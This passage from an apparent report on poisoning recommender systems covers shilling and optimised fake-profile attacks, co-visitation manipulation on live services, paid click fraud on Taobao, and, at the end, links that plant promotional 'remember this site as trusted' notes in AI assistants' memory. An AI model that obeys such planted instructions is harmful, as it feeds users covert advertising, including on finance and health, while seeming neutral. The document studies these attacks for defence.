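The comparison with Tay also applies to public embarrassment, whichever mechanism caused Tay's output. A customer might trick a bank's assistant into recommending something absurd and post a screenshot. The bank would look foolish even if no other customer received that advice. To prevent this, the bank would need better controls on the assistant's replies, and cleaning the training data wouldn't help.

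Tay is much less useful as a guide to commercial attacks. The trolls wanted people to see the result, whereas a fund's promoter wants nobody to notice. Tay's tweets were public and readers needed no expertise to recognise them as wrong, so Microsoft learned of the problem within hours and with little effort. A recommender shows each customer a separate list, so to discover that fund B has moved up, someone has to compare lists over time and know roughly where B would have ranked on honest data. Poor returns wouldn't reveal the attack either, since honestly recommended funds also lose money.

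A firm would also find it harder to recover from a poisoned fund recommender. Tay was an experiment that few people depended on, so Microsoft could stop the offensive tweets by switching it off. Customers who bought a fund because of a manipulated ranking would still own it after the firm corrected the ranking. The firm would also have a commercial reason to keep its recommender running while it worked out which clicks to delete.

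Toxicity filters have no close equivalent for financial products, because they look for language that is offensive in itself. The sentence "Consider fund B" is acceptable unless the fund is wrong for the customer or an attacker planted the recommendation.

The backdoor experiments are a better model for this kind of attack than Tay is. With repetitive insults and an injection rate of 10 per cent, BlenderBot was abusive in reply to 0.56 per cent of harmless messages without the trigger, but the trigger produced abuse 71 per cent of the time. A tester who sent 100 harmless messages without the trigger would have had about a 43 per cent chance of seeing any abuse (1 − 0.9944¹⁰⁰). If the planted reply had been a plausible product recommendation instead of an insult, the tester could have seen it without recognising it as an attack.

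## Fake users in a recommender's training data

Researchers have tested fake users in recommenders for more than twenty years. They usually take a public set of ratings, add profiles an attacker might create, train a recommender on the mixture and check how often it now suggests one chosen product, the target item. Early researchers called this kind of attack shilling, after the accomplices who praise a seller's goods from within the crowd. Their experiments predate the 2006 attack on worm signatures that the US standards institute lists as the first known case of poisoning.

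### Recommenders that copy similar users

A simple recommender predicts a customer's rating of an item by averaging the ratings of similar customers. Suppose it uses the ten most similar users who have rated fund B on a five-point scale. If all ten gave B a 2, the prediction is 2.0. If four of the ten are fake profiles that gave B a 5, the prediction rises to (6 × 2 + 4 × 5) / 10 = 3.2. With seven fake profiles it is 4.1, which may well put B on the customer's list of recommendations.

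Giving B a 5 is easy. The harder part is getting the recommender to treat a fake profile as similar to real customers, and for that the profile has to rate other products too, which researchers call filler items. The early literature describes three ways of doing this:

- In a random attack, the filler ratings are random numbers with roughly the same mean and spread as all the ratings on the site.
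- In an average attack, the profile rates each filler item close to that item's own average. Most people like good films more than bad ones, so a profile that follows the averages agrees a little with almost everyone.
- In a bandwagon attack, some of the filler items are very popular ones, which many real users have also rated. In the version that Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) tested in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a tenth of the filler items came from the most popular tenth of the catalogue.

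*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, attributes recommenders' vulnerability mostly to their openness and their reliance on users' judgements. To carry out an average attack, an attacker needs to know each item's average rating, but many sites publish this.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tried the random and average attacks on data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. The data held 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. Their user-based recommender looked for the 20 most similar users who had rated a film, and predicted

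p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v) × (r(v,i) − r̄(v)) / Σ |w(u,v)|,

where r̄(u) is user u's average rating, r(v,i) is neighbour v's rating of film i and w(u,v) measures how similar the two users are. Subtracting each neighbour's own average corrects for people who rate everything high or low. It also limits the attacker. A random-attack profile averages about 3.6, so a 5 for the target counts as +1.4. If fake profiles take all 20 places, the prediction comes out 1.4 above the customer's own average, which is still plenty to get a film recommended.

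Random ratings can make a fake profile similar to a real customer by chance. A customer who has rated 50 films will have a correlation above 0.1, the recommender's cut-off, with about a quarter of such profiles. An attacker who adds 100 fake profiles therefore has roughly 24 candidates for 20 places. They compete only with real users who have rated the target film, so they face hardly any competition if it has just eight real ratings. Consistent with this, Lam and Riedl found that the fewer ratings a film had, the more the attack increased its appearances in the user-based recommender's lists.

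They also attacked an item-based recommender, which predicts a customer's rating of a film from that customer's ratings of similar films. They chose 22 target films and counted how many appeared, on average, in a user's top 40. The table shows their percentage changes as approximate numbers of films.

| Attack | Fake profiles | User-based recommender | Item-based recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
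| Random | 25 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Random | 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 25 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 100 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

With 100 average-attack profiles, films the attacker had chosen made up more than a quarter of a typical user's top 40. The attack affected the item-based recommender much less. Its formula suggests that this is because it averages the customer's own ratings of similar films, so a fake user's 5 for the target never enters the average. If a customer gave the similar films a 3 and a 4, the prediction cannot rise above 4 unless fake users change which films count as similar. When Lam and Riedl enlarged the user-based recommender's neighbourhood from 20 users to 500, the attack became slightly easier.

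A hundred fake profiles made up only 1.3 per cent of all users, but each one rated every film on the site, so together they supplied about 340,000 ratings, a quarter of the total. Lam and Riedl had the profiles rate every film because their recommender gave less weight to users with few ratings in common. They conceded that an operator could easily spot such profiles by their number of ratings. But an operator who watched only the usual measure of accuracy, the average error of the predictions, would have seen it rise by at most 0.023 of a point.

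### Matrix factorisation

Many commercial recommenders use matrix factorisation instead of looking up neighbours. It gives each user u a short list of numbers, the vector x(u), and each item i a vector y(i). To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching entries and adds them up. A user with the vector (2, 0.5) and an item with the vector (1.5, 1) give 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. Training chooses the vectors that make

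Σ (r(u,i) − x(u)·y(i))² + λ (Σ |x(u)|² + Σ |y(i)|²)

as small as possible. The first sum covers only the ratings that users have actually given. The second part penalises large entries, with a weight λ, so that the model doesn't fit every accident in the data.

Fake users can change real users' predictions because all users share the item vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number, every user's number is fixed at 1 and λ is zero. The best number for an item is then the mean of its ratings. If ten real users gave fund B a 2 and five fake users give it a 5, B's number rises from 2 to 3, and so does the prediction for every customer. If a hundred real users had given B a 2, the same five fakes would raise it only to 2.14. Real vectors are longer and users' vectors change as well, but fake ratings still count for more on items that few real people have rated.

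### Optimising the fake ratings

The random and average attacks do not depend on how the recommender works. An attacker who knows the training method can do better by solving the two-level optimisation problem introduced earlier. For a recommender, P is the set of fake ratings, and w\*(P) is the user and item vectors produced by training on real and fake ratings together. The attacker can add only a limited number of fake users, each with a limited number of ratings on the normal scale. Within these limits, the attacker looks for the P that makes G(w\*(P)) as large as possible, where G measures the attacker's goal, such as the average predicted rating of fund B among real customers.

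Trial and error would be very slow, because an attacker with a thousand fake ratings would have to retrain the model a thousand times to learn whether each rating should go up or down. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) found a way to estimate all thousand directions after training once. Their method uses the fact that once training has found the best vectors, the slope of the training loss is zero. This gives a set of equations that the vectors and the fake ratings must satisfy together. If a fake rating changes slightly, the vectors must also change for the equations to hold, and the attacker can calculate by how much without retraining.

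For the target's vector y, the answer has a simple form. If a fake user with vector x raises their rating of the target by a small amount, y moves by that amount times

(λI + S)⁻¹ x,

where I is the identity matrix and S adds up the products x xᵀ for everyone who has rated the target. Each additional honest rater makes S larger and the movement smaller, as in the example with ten and a hundred customers. The attacker then multiplies this effect on the vectors by the effect of the vectors on G, and has the gradient of the goal with respect to every fake rating. The rest is a loop: train, move each fake rating a little in the direction that helps, clip any that have left the allowed range and train again. The gradient is only approximate, since the calculation holds real users' vectors still while the fake ratings change.

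Li and colleagues used the same procedure for attacks on availability and on integrity. For availability, G measures how far all the predictions have moved from their original values. For integrity, it adds up the predicted ratings of chosen items. An attacker can also subtract the first measure from the second to raise one item's predicted ratings while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible. The promoter of fund B would want that version, because customers and staff are less likely to notice a change if the rest of each list stays the same.

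On MovieLens data from 138,000 users, both optimised attacks served the attacker's goals better than random fake ratings did. A statistical test could distinguish the stronger attack's fake profiles from real ones because the attack chose its filler films at random. A second version, which kept each rating close to what real users gave the film, was slightly less effective but passed the test.

Li and colleagues measured success by predicted ratings, but a customer sees a list of recommendations. If B's predicted rating rises from 2 to 3 and the tenth item on the list has 4.5, the customer sees no change. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) therefore tried to raise the hit ratio, the share of real users whose recommendation list contains the target item. The hit ratio has no useful slope to optimise, because an item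 is either on a list or not, so they replaced it with a smooth penalty that shrinks as the target overtakes the items in each user's top ten. They also optimised for only the 400 real users with the most influence on the target's predicted rating, and built the fake profiles one at a time.

The approach has also been applied to recommenders that don't use matrix factorisation. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) treats an attack on neighbour-based recommenders as an optimisation problem, and Fang and colleagues extended their own attack to a recommender that takes random walks between users and the items they have rated.

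### How far the target items rose

Fang and colleagues used Yelp reviews and Amazon ratings of digital music. Each fake user gave the target the top rating and rated up to 20 filler items. Huang and colleagues attacked NeuMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They used two sets of MovieLens ratings and a record of the artists tagged by users of the music site Last.fm, and gave each fake user 30 filler items.

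In both studies, the attacker knew the recommender's design and all of its training data. The table shows the hit ratio, in per cent, for targets the researchers picked at random. Five per cent fake users means five for every hundred real ones.

| Data | Recommender | Real users | No attack | 0.5% fake users | 5% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Matrix factorisation | 11,534 | 0.15 | 22.6 | 68.1 |
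| Amazon music | Matrix factorisation | 8,844 | 0.17 | 15.2 | 60.2 |
| MovieLens, small | NeuMF | 943 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.51 |
| MovieLens, large | NeuMF | 6,040 | 0.17 | not tested | 0.99 |
| Last.fm | NeuMF | 701 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 2.43 |

On Yelp, about 58 fake accounts put an arbitrary business into the top ten recommendations of more than a fifth of all users. Yelp's data has 20 ratings per business on average, so a typical target received nearly three fake top ratings for every honest one. On Amazon, where the average item had fewer than six ratings, the ratio was about eight to one. The poisoning rate was about half a per cent of users across the dataset, but fake ratings made up around three-quarters or more of the target's total. A small overall rate can therefore make the attack sound subtle and hide how much of the evidence about its target is fake.

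The results for NeuMF are much weaker. On the small MovieLens set, 47 fake users got the target recommended to about 14 real users, up from 2. On the large set, 302 fake users raised that number from about 10 to 60. An attacker who had to pay for each account would get a poor return.

Huang and colleagues emphasise relative increases, which sound more alarming than absolute ones. They report that 5 per cent of fake users got unpopular artists on Last.fm recommended to about 52.6 times more people. In absolute terms, the hit ratio rose from 0.03 to 1.61 per cent, or from fewer than one user in 701 to about 11, using 35 fake accounts. The average artist is a fairer comparison. With ten places on each list and 1,594 artists, the average hit ratio must be 10 / 1,594, or 0.63 per cent. The attack raised a rarely recommended artist to between two and three times that level, which is a real gain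 for the artist but far from control of the service's recommendations.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that neural recommenders are safer. One difference that probably matters a great deal is how they treat ratings. Fang and colleagues' recommender learns only from the ratings people gave, so a business with 58 top ratings and 20 mixed ones scores highly for almost every user. Huang and colleagues recorded every rating as 1 and every missing rating as 0, so a top rating counts no more than a poor one, and the many users who never rated the target count against it. A savings app that learns mainly from what customers view is closer to Huang and colleagues' setup.

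Cruder attacks often did nearly as well as optimised ones. On Yelp, with 1 per cent fake users, the rating-based attack from 2016 reached a hit ratio of 41.6 per cent, compared with 44.2 for Fang and colleagues' optimised attack. Optimisation made more difference with very few fake accounts. At 0.3 per cent, it nearly tripled the hit ratio, from 2.2 to 6.4 per cent. On Last.fm, an attack using random filler items reached 2.16 per cent, compared with 2.43 for the optimised attack, and a bandwagon attack did worse than the random one. The main exception was unpopular films in the small MovieLens set, where the optimised attack reached 2.06 per cent and no other attack exceeded 0.33.

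Huang and colleagues' attack seems to get that advantage from its choice of filler items. It trains a copy of the recommender, adds a fake user who likes the target, and uses as filler the other films that the copy predicts this user would like. Each time the attack uses a film, it lowers that film's chance of being picked again, so that the target becomes linked to many parts of the catalogue. On the small MovieLens set, the attack did best with about 20 filler films and weakened with more.

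### What the experiments assume

Real attackers may not know this much. A fund promoter, for example, can't download every customer's history from a savings app. Li and colleagues defend the assumption as a worst case, citing the rule in cryptography that a system should be secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They add that an insider could reveal the algorithm. Huang and colleagues point out that ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, so an attacker can collect them with a simple program. Their argument works for shops and review sites but is weak for a financial app, where customers' choices are private.

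The researchers also tested attackers who knew less. When Huang and colleagues' attacker saw 30 per cent of the ratings in the large MovieLens set, the hit ratio fell only from 0.99 to 0.92 per cent. An attacker who guessed the wrong neural network still got random targets on the small set recommended to about 5.5 times more users. Fang and colleagues hid part of the ratings and the length of the vectors, and their attack still beat the older one. It improved as the attacker saw more ratings. But their attacker knew that the recommender used matrix factorisation, and was first shown the ratings closest to the target, which are probably the most useful.

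The plain attacks may be the better reply to the objection. A random attack on the large MovieLens set needed no knowledge of individual users and reached 0.69 per cent, about 70 per cent of what the fully informed attacker managed. Knowledge makes an attack more efficient, especially when the product is obscure or the accounts are few, but an attacker without it can still be effective.

The small size of the datasets is a more serious problem. The hit ratios come from services with between 701 and 11,534 users, and 5 per cent of a service with ten million customers would be 500,000 fake accounts. Whether an attacker would need that many depends on how the recommender learns. The formula for matrix factorisation suggests that what matters is the number of fake ratings relative to honest ratings of the same item. If so, a few dozen accounts could promote an obscure fund even on a very large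 platform. But if every customer who ignores the fund counts against it, the attacker needs more accounts as the platform grows. Experiments on small datasets can't show which is true, because the number of fake accounts needed is similar in both cases.

Each experiment also tests the service at a single moment. The researchers add all the fake users at once, train the model and measure the recommendation lists, so they miss the feedback and dilution that regular retraining brings. Averaging the results also hides some variation due to chance. Huang and colleagues trained their recommender 30 times for each test because its results were unstable, but a promoter's results would depend on the latest training run alone.

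Leaving out customers' reactions probably makes the attacks look weaker than they would be. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which users who saw a manipulated prediction moved their own ratings towards it. It isn't clear whether they had changed their minds or were only being agreeable, but either way their honest accounts would have passed the attacker's opinion on to the next round of training. A hit ratio can also overstate an attack's effect, because it counts only whether an item appeared, and some customers who see fund B in ninth place will never open it.

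The main results were also measured without any attempt to detect fake accounts. When Fang and colleagues first removed the users a detector flagged, the hit ratio on Yelp with 0.5 per cent fake users fell from 22.6 to 4.7 per cent. With 5 per cent fake users, it fell only to 45 per cent.

### Federated and language-model recommenders

In a federated recommender, customers' ratings stay on their phones. The phones receive the current item vectors from the server and send back changes to those vectors. This protects privacy, but it also lets an attacker see and alter more. Anyone who takes part receives the item vectors, which attackers in the earlier experiments had to estimate or were assumed to know.

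The attacker can also skip the fake ratings. In a simple version of matrix factorisation, the change that a phone reports for an item's vector is proportional to

(r − x·y) x,

the error in the prediction times the user's own vector. Suppose again that vectors are single numbers, with x = 1 and y = 2, and that the server moves y by a tenth of what each phone reports. A phone that follows the rules can claim at most a rating of 5, which moves y by 0.3. A hijacked phone can report any number at all. The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) cites a model-poisoning attack on federated recommenders called FedRecAttack. The server can cap the size of each update, but it can't check whether the rating behind an update looks plausible, because it never sees the rating.

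Recommenders built on language models take text as input, such as product descriptions, reviews or a customer's history written out in words. The seller writes the product description, so the promoter of fund B could try to influence the ranking through its wording, without opening any accounts. If the description affects the ranking only while the model processes it, this is closer to evasion or indirect prompt injection. It becomes poisoning when the operator trains the model on the descriptions. Fake accounts remain a threat if the operator fine-tunes the model on what customers clicked.

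Hit ratios measured on older recommenders are a poor guide to how many fake accounts a language-model recommender would withstand. Matrix factorisation uses only users' ratings, so the first few dozen ratings of a new fund, real or fake, determine where it ranks. A language model can use the fund's description to rank it before anyone has clicked on it. That might make fake clicks less effective on obscure products and misleading descriptions more effective, but testing this would require experiments on the same catalogue with both kinds of recommender.

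## Tests and abuse on recommenders in public service

Experiments on stored ratings can't show whether an attack would work on a running platform, with its own filters, frequent updates and millions of honest users. Two groups of academics have tried attacks on live services and published the results, in 2013 and 2017. The services have had years to change since then, so the results may not apply to them today. More recent evidence comes from online marketplaces, where sellers pay for fake clicks, orders and reviews.

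### Planting a history in one person's account

The attacks in *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) changed the record of what a single person had watched, searched for or viewed. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site. If the visitor is logged in to YouTube, YouTube treats the request as the visitor's own, so the attacker needs no password. The visitor notices nothing, because the page can hide the request in an invisible frame or image.

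An attacker could fake a YouTube view with two requests, one reporting that the user had started a video and another that they had watched it for a long time. To promote a target video, the attacker faked views of other videos that YouTube already associated with it. Some of those views also led YouTube to suggest videos the attacker didn't want. For these, the attacker sent only the first request, so YouTube recorded them as watched but not enjoyed and stopped suggesting them.

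The researchers chose 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers, attacked a new account for each one and then opened 114 test videos. The chosen channel filled both personalised places beside every test video. These were easy conditions, because the accounts had no other history to compete with the fake one. The attack also didn't affect most of the 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video, because YouTube didn't personalise them.

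A harder test used 22 volunteers with long viewing histories. Fourteen of them (64 per cent) saw a promoted video beside all three videos they chose to watch. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from 43 to 80 per cent. The attack tended to work less often on accounts with longer histories, though it succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time on one with almost 3,500 past views.

Google personalised search results using a person's last few searches and their whole search history. Xing and colleagues attacked each kind of personalisation separately by planting searches related to the page they wanted to promote.

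| Page's original position | Attack through recent searches | Attack through whole history |
|---|---|---|
| First page of results, but not first place | 371 of 846 moved up (44%) | 851 of 4,959 moved up (17%) |
| Second or third page | 358 of 1,290 reached the first page (28%) | 80 of 11,020 reached the first page (0.7%) |

The attack that used recent searches wore off after four searches or ten minutes, and most of the pages it promoted rose by only one or two places. For the attack that used the whole search history, the researchers counted a promotion only if it lasted through 20 unrelated searches. They tried 25 sets of planted searches for each page and kept the best, so an attacker with one attempt would succeed less often than the table suggests.

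Amazon based part of its homepage on the visitor's latest search and recently viewed products, which it stored in the browser. A page that forged a search for a particular juicer could therefore fill part of the homepage with juicers. The attack worked for about 78 per cent of 3,200 best-selling products, but for only 5 per cent of gift cards, where searches tended to bring up Amazon's own cards. It worked less well for obscure products, because Amazon had few purchases linking them to other products.

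In most of these cases, the attacker changed the input that the recommender used for one person rather than poisoning a learned model, so everyone else's recommendations stayed the same. The most similar attack is putting a false note in an AI assistant's memory, which also affects one user over time. Pollution would become data poisoning if the service later trained its shared model on the forged histories, and an attacker with a popular enough website could forge many of them.

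One of the YouTube experiments included a small poisoning attack. Xing and colleagues uploaded two new videos and had volunteers watch one after the other, which gave each video fewer than 70 views. This was enough for YouTube to link the two in its shared records. When the researchers faked a view of the first video in a new account, YouTube suggested the second, listing it first beside 80 of the 114 test videos. It didn't suggest either video to new accounts that the researchers hadn't attacked.

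### How fake views change a list for everyone

Many shops have a list headed "people who viewed this also viewed". A simple way to produce it is to count shared views, as in the savings-app example, and adjust for how popular each item is. Without the adjustment, the site's best-sellers would appear beside everything. One common score for items A and T is

s(A,T) = c(A,T) / √(v(A) × v(T)),

where c(A,T) is the number of sessions that included both items, and v(A) and v(T) are their total views. The shop lists the items with the highest scores beside A.

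Suppose A is a coffee machine with 1,000 views. A rival's grinder, B, has 400 views and shares 200 of them with A, so it scores 200 / √(1,000 × 400) = 0.316. The attacker's grinder, T, has 50 views and shares 5, so it scores 0.022. The attacker runs a script that opens A's page and then T's. Each fake session adds one view to A, one to T and one to the number they share.

| Fake sessions | Score of rival B | Score of target T |
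|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.309 | 0.170 |
| 100 | 0.302 | 0.258 |
| 129 | 0.2976 | 0.2981 |

After 129 sessions, T ranks above B for everyone who looks at the coffee machine. This recommender learns only from the shop's counts, so the attack is data poisoning. The attacker doesn't need access to any customer's account.

The number of sessions an attacker needs depends heavily on the formula. Yang and Gong (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, trace the square-root version to a publication by Amazon. They report that YouTube's published method divided by the product of the two view counts, without the square root. This favours unpopular items more strongly, and in the example the attacker would need 41 sessions instead of 129. YouTube partly guarded against this by leaving out videos with very few views.

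Popular rivals are harder to overtake. If A and B had ten times as many views and ten times as many in common, the attacker would need 1,039 sessions under the square-root formula. But the platform's total size doesn't affect the calculation, so an attacker on a very large site can choose a page with modest traffic, where a few hundred visits are enough, then repeat the attack on other pages. Small experiments are a better guide to large services for this kind of recommender than for one that lowers an item's score for every customer who ignores it.

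An attacker can also use fake sessions to remove a competitor's item from a list. This usually takes more sessions, because the attacker has to push several other items above the competitor's.

### Three weeks on five services

Yang and Gong tested these attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each service, they picked 20 items at random to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating view counts and other figures that the services kept private, then attacked for three weeks. Every 12 hours, their software checked the results and chose new pages if attacks on the old ones kept failing.

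The researchers used one Windows server, which opened pairs of pages in the same browser session at random intervals so that the visits didn't form a pattern. A commercial service costing about $10 a month let the server switch between more than 100 internet addresses around the world. On YouTube, the researchers limited themselves to about 2,400 fake co-views every 12 hours and left each video playing for about three minutes. None of the five services required the software to prove it was human.

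By the end, each promoted YouTube video appeared beside more than 200 other videos on average. Those videos had more than 600,000 views in total, or around 3,000 each, but most of these views came before the attack, so the total doesn't measure how many people saw the promoted video. Yang and Gong avoided popular videos because their server couldn't have produced enough traffic. They couldn't measure how many people clicked on a promoted video.

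The attacks had smaller effects on the other services. Promoted restaurants appeared beside more than 20 others on Yelp, and promoted people gained about 15 places on other members' LinkedIn pages. Attacks on eBay failed more often than those on YouTube. Yang and Gong attribute this to having to guess how much traffic each page needed, because eBay hid its view counts. eBay also gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so they had to create ten fake accounts. On Amazon they could test only slow-selling products, because once a product sold more than about five times in a certain period, Amazon replaced the list based on views with one based on purchases.

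The promotion results are hard to explain by chance, since a randomly chosen video wouldn't turn up beside hundreds of pages selected by the attacker without the attack. The demotion results are less certain, because recommendation lists change anyway over three weeks and the researchers didn't report how often similar items disappeared from lists they hadn't attacked.

Both groups limited the harm they caused, which also limited what they could learn. Xing and colleagues worked mostly with new accounts and promoted only one channel to their volunteers, to avoid inconveniencing them. Yang and Gong altered lists that the public saw, and argued that no known method could have produced their results without some effect on real systems. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the services and confirmed that the work was exempt from ethics board review. They discuss the risks to the services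 and to users who might see an odd recommendation, but don't mention the sellers, restaurants and individuals whose pages they tried to remove from other pages' lists. These people may have lost business or attention and hadn't agreed to take part.

Neither study can show how vulnerable the same services are now. Xing and colleagues described their attacks as fragile and said each service could block them fairly easily, for example by accepting only requests with a token it had issued. Yang and Gong didn't know whether fake co-views would work against a more complex, deep-learning recommender that Google researchers had already proposed for YouTube. Their paper doesn't describe any changes the five services made after hearing about the attacks. A service could have fixed the specific weakness and still have a recommender that learns from clicks anyone can produce.

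### Clicks, orders and reviews for sale

Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, have used much the same attack that Yang and Gong tested. In a "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, hired workers click on both popular products and a low-quality one. The recommender learns that the products belong together and shows the low-quality one to people who look at the popular ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, presented what they believed was the first research on detecting this attack. By 2023 a team that included Alibaba staff was calling the attack a common kind of fraud on Taobao.

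In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 3.09 million links between about a million Taobao customers and the products they had clicked. The platform had labelled 0.62 per cent of the links, roughly 19,000, as fraudulent. In a second dataset, released for a public competition, the figure was 2.86 per cent. These percentages can't be used to estimate fraud across Taobao, because Yu and colleagues don't explain how the links were selected and most of the links had no label.

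The study by Yu and colleagues is the best evidence that people poison recommenders for profit, since it comes from inside a platform and describes attacks aimed at the recommender itself. They measured how accurately software could recognise the fake clicks, but didn't report how many places a typical product rose or how much more it sold, so the study doesn't show how well the attacks worked.

Fake orders are a related trade. *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015) tracked five websites where Taobao sellers advertised for people to place fake orders. In two months, more than 11,000 sellers posted 219,165 tasks. The researchers also posed as part-time workers on one such site, 88sxy.com, to see who was hiring. According to Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, sellers there typically paid about 50 cents per order and wanted to move up in Taobao's search results.

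The low price matters because Yang and Gong did not test recommendations based on purchases, reasoning that buying the products would cost too much. It would for an outsider, but a seller who arranges a fake purchase of their own product gets most of the money back, so the main expense is presumably the worker's fee. Requiring a purchase before a customer's behaviour counts would therefore deter a rival or a vandal much more than it would deter the seller.

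*Detecting Crowdturfing 'Add to Favorites' Activities in Online Shopping* describes sellers who hire crowds to add products to their favourites, which many shopping search engines use in ranking. The workers are ordinary shoppers most of the time, and they search, browse and click before saving the item, as a real customer might. A real person's account with a few paid actions may be harder to recognise than the fake profiles in laboratory attacks, which contain only invented ratings.

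Bought reviews work differently, because they first affect the people who read them. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied private groups on Facebook and other sites where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. They collected data on these markets by hand, then tracked the products' ratings, sales rank, prices and advertising on Amazon. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating and number of reviews.

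Sellers may buy reviews at the same time as they advertise or cut prices, so a rise in sales wouldn't prove that the reviews caused it. To separate these effects, the researchers used a sudden but temporary change in Amazon's policy, which altered the amount of manipulation for reasons unrelated to any one seller's plans. They concluded that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

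The extra sales have at least two possible causes. Shoppers may have trusted the reviews, or Amazon's software may have shown the products to more people. Only the second could involve poisoning, and we can't tell from the overall effect on sales how much each contributed. The two can also reinforce each other, because a recommender that learns from purchases will count sales won by fake reviews as real interest.

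The table separates these practices by what they change.

| Practice | What changes first | Is it poisoning of a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged views or searches in one person's history | That person's recommendations | Not unless the service also trains its shared model on them |
| Fake co-views and "coattails" clicks | The list that everyone sees beside a product | Yes |
| Fake orders and favourites | A product's sales or popularity figures | Yes if a model learns its ranking from them; no if they only feed a fixed formula |
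| Bought reviews | What shoppers read, and the average rating | Only if a recommender learns from the ratings, the text or the resulting sales |

The categories depend on how each platform uses its data, which outsiders usually don't know. One five-star review could deceive a shopper, raise a product's average rating and become a training example. So figures for fake reviews shouldn't be read as figures for poisoning, because they would include reviews that never affected a recommender and leave out fake clicks, which can also alter a ranking.

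### Why successful attacks rarely become public

A successful attack on a recommender looks like a product becoming popular, so a competitor who drops in the rankings can't tell whether customers' tastes have changed. Usually only the platform has the records to work out how the rankings would have looked without the fake activity.

Even the platform may not know which links are fraudulent. In the larger Taobao dataset, staff had labelled 0.62 per cent of links as fraudulent and 3.53 per cent as legitimate, which left about 96 per cent unlabelled. Yu and colleagues explain that expert labelling is accurate but slow and expensive. The experts labelled some links as fraudulent without being fully convinced. To get examples it could be sure of, the team hired buyers and sellers to attack Taobao under rules the team set.

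Detection software doesn't remove this difficulty, because researchers test it against the same labels. In its test on the Taobao data, Yu and colleagues' system found 98 per cent of the links labelled as fraud, and 93 per cent of the links it flagged had that label. On the competition data, only 62 per cent of the links it flagged were labelled as fraud. Neither test could count attacks that the experts had missed, which are likely to include the most successful ones.

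Platforms also have reasons to keep quiet about the cases they do find. Yu and colleagues write that fraud damages a platform's reputation and can drive users away, and announcing it could have the same effect. Other sellers could also learn from a detailed account which methods had worked and for how long. These incentives plausibly explain the lack of public cases, though nobody can measure how many cases companies have withheld.

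Some cases are also missed because of how people label them. A marketplace's fraud team may record a coattails attack as click fraud, and a regulator may treat bought reviews as false advertising. Neither would necessarily report an attack on machine learning, so someone searching for poisoning incidents would find Tay but miss the hired clickers on Taobao. Much of what outsiders know about this trade comes from the advertisements sellers have to post to recruit workers, and a fund promoter who writes a script and tells nobody doesn't need to post one.

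## Promotional instructions planted in AI assistants' memory, 2026

On 10 February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that businesses were trying to get AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot to recommend them, by using links to ask the assistants to remember them as trusted sources. The researchers called this AI Recommendation Poisoning. Their report is good evidence that companies tried it, but it doesn't establish that anyone received different advice as a result.

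### From a button to a stored note

Most major assistants accept text as part of a web address, so a link can open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Websites use such links for "Summarize with AI" buttons, which save readers from copying an article into the assistant. The site's owner writes the prompt and, after the request for a summary, can add an instruction to remember the site as a reliable source on its subject.

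Users can see this request, but someone who only wants a summary has little reason to read it. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's screenshots, in which the full text appears when the user hovers over the button and again in the assistant's input box after the click.

Without memory, the request would matter only in that one conversation. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe what memory adds with two formulas:

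M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the set of notes the assistant already holds, and U is what the user sends, including any attached text. W selects what to save, which produces the updated notes, M′. In a later conversation, the user sends U′, R retrieves the relevant notes from M′, and G generates the answer, y. The attacker affects U only once, but the note planted in M′ can still influence y when U′ contains nothing from the attacker.

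Microsoft demonstrated this with a fictitious website about productivity. According to The Decoder, the assistant turned the site's claim about itself into a stored entry that treated the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional material in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

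One link from a financial blog contained a prompt for the assistant to summarise a post and to treat the blog as the main source on cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations. The prompt did not mention a particular coin or fund. If an assistant followed it and later consulted the blog, the owner could decide what to promote after the prompt was planted.

Microsoft adds that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust the comments on it, which anyone can write. The promoter of fund B could then benefit from the blog's planted note by posting a comment there. Other companies tried to insert whole passages of advertising copy, with product features and selling points.

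The researchers traced the trend to freely available tools, including website plugins and CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website. The makers market these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory", so some site owners may have thought they were installing an ordinary marketing tool.

### What the count leaves out

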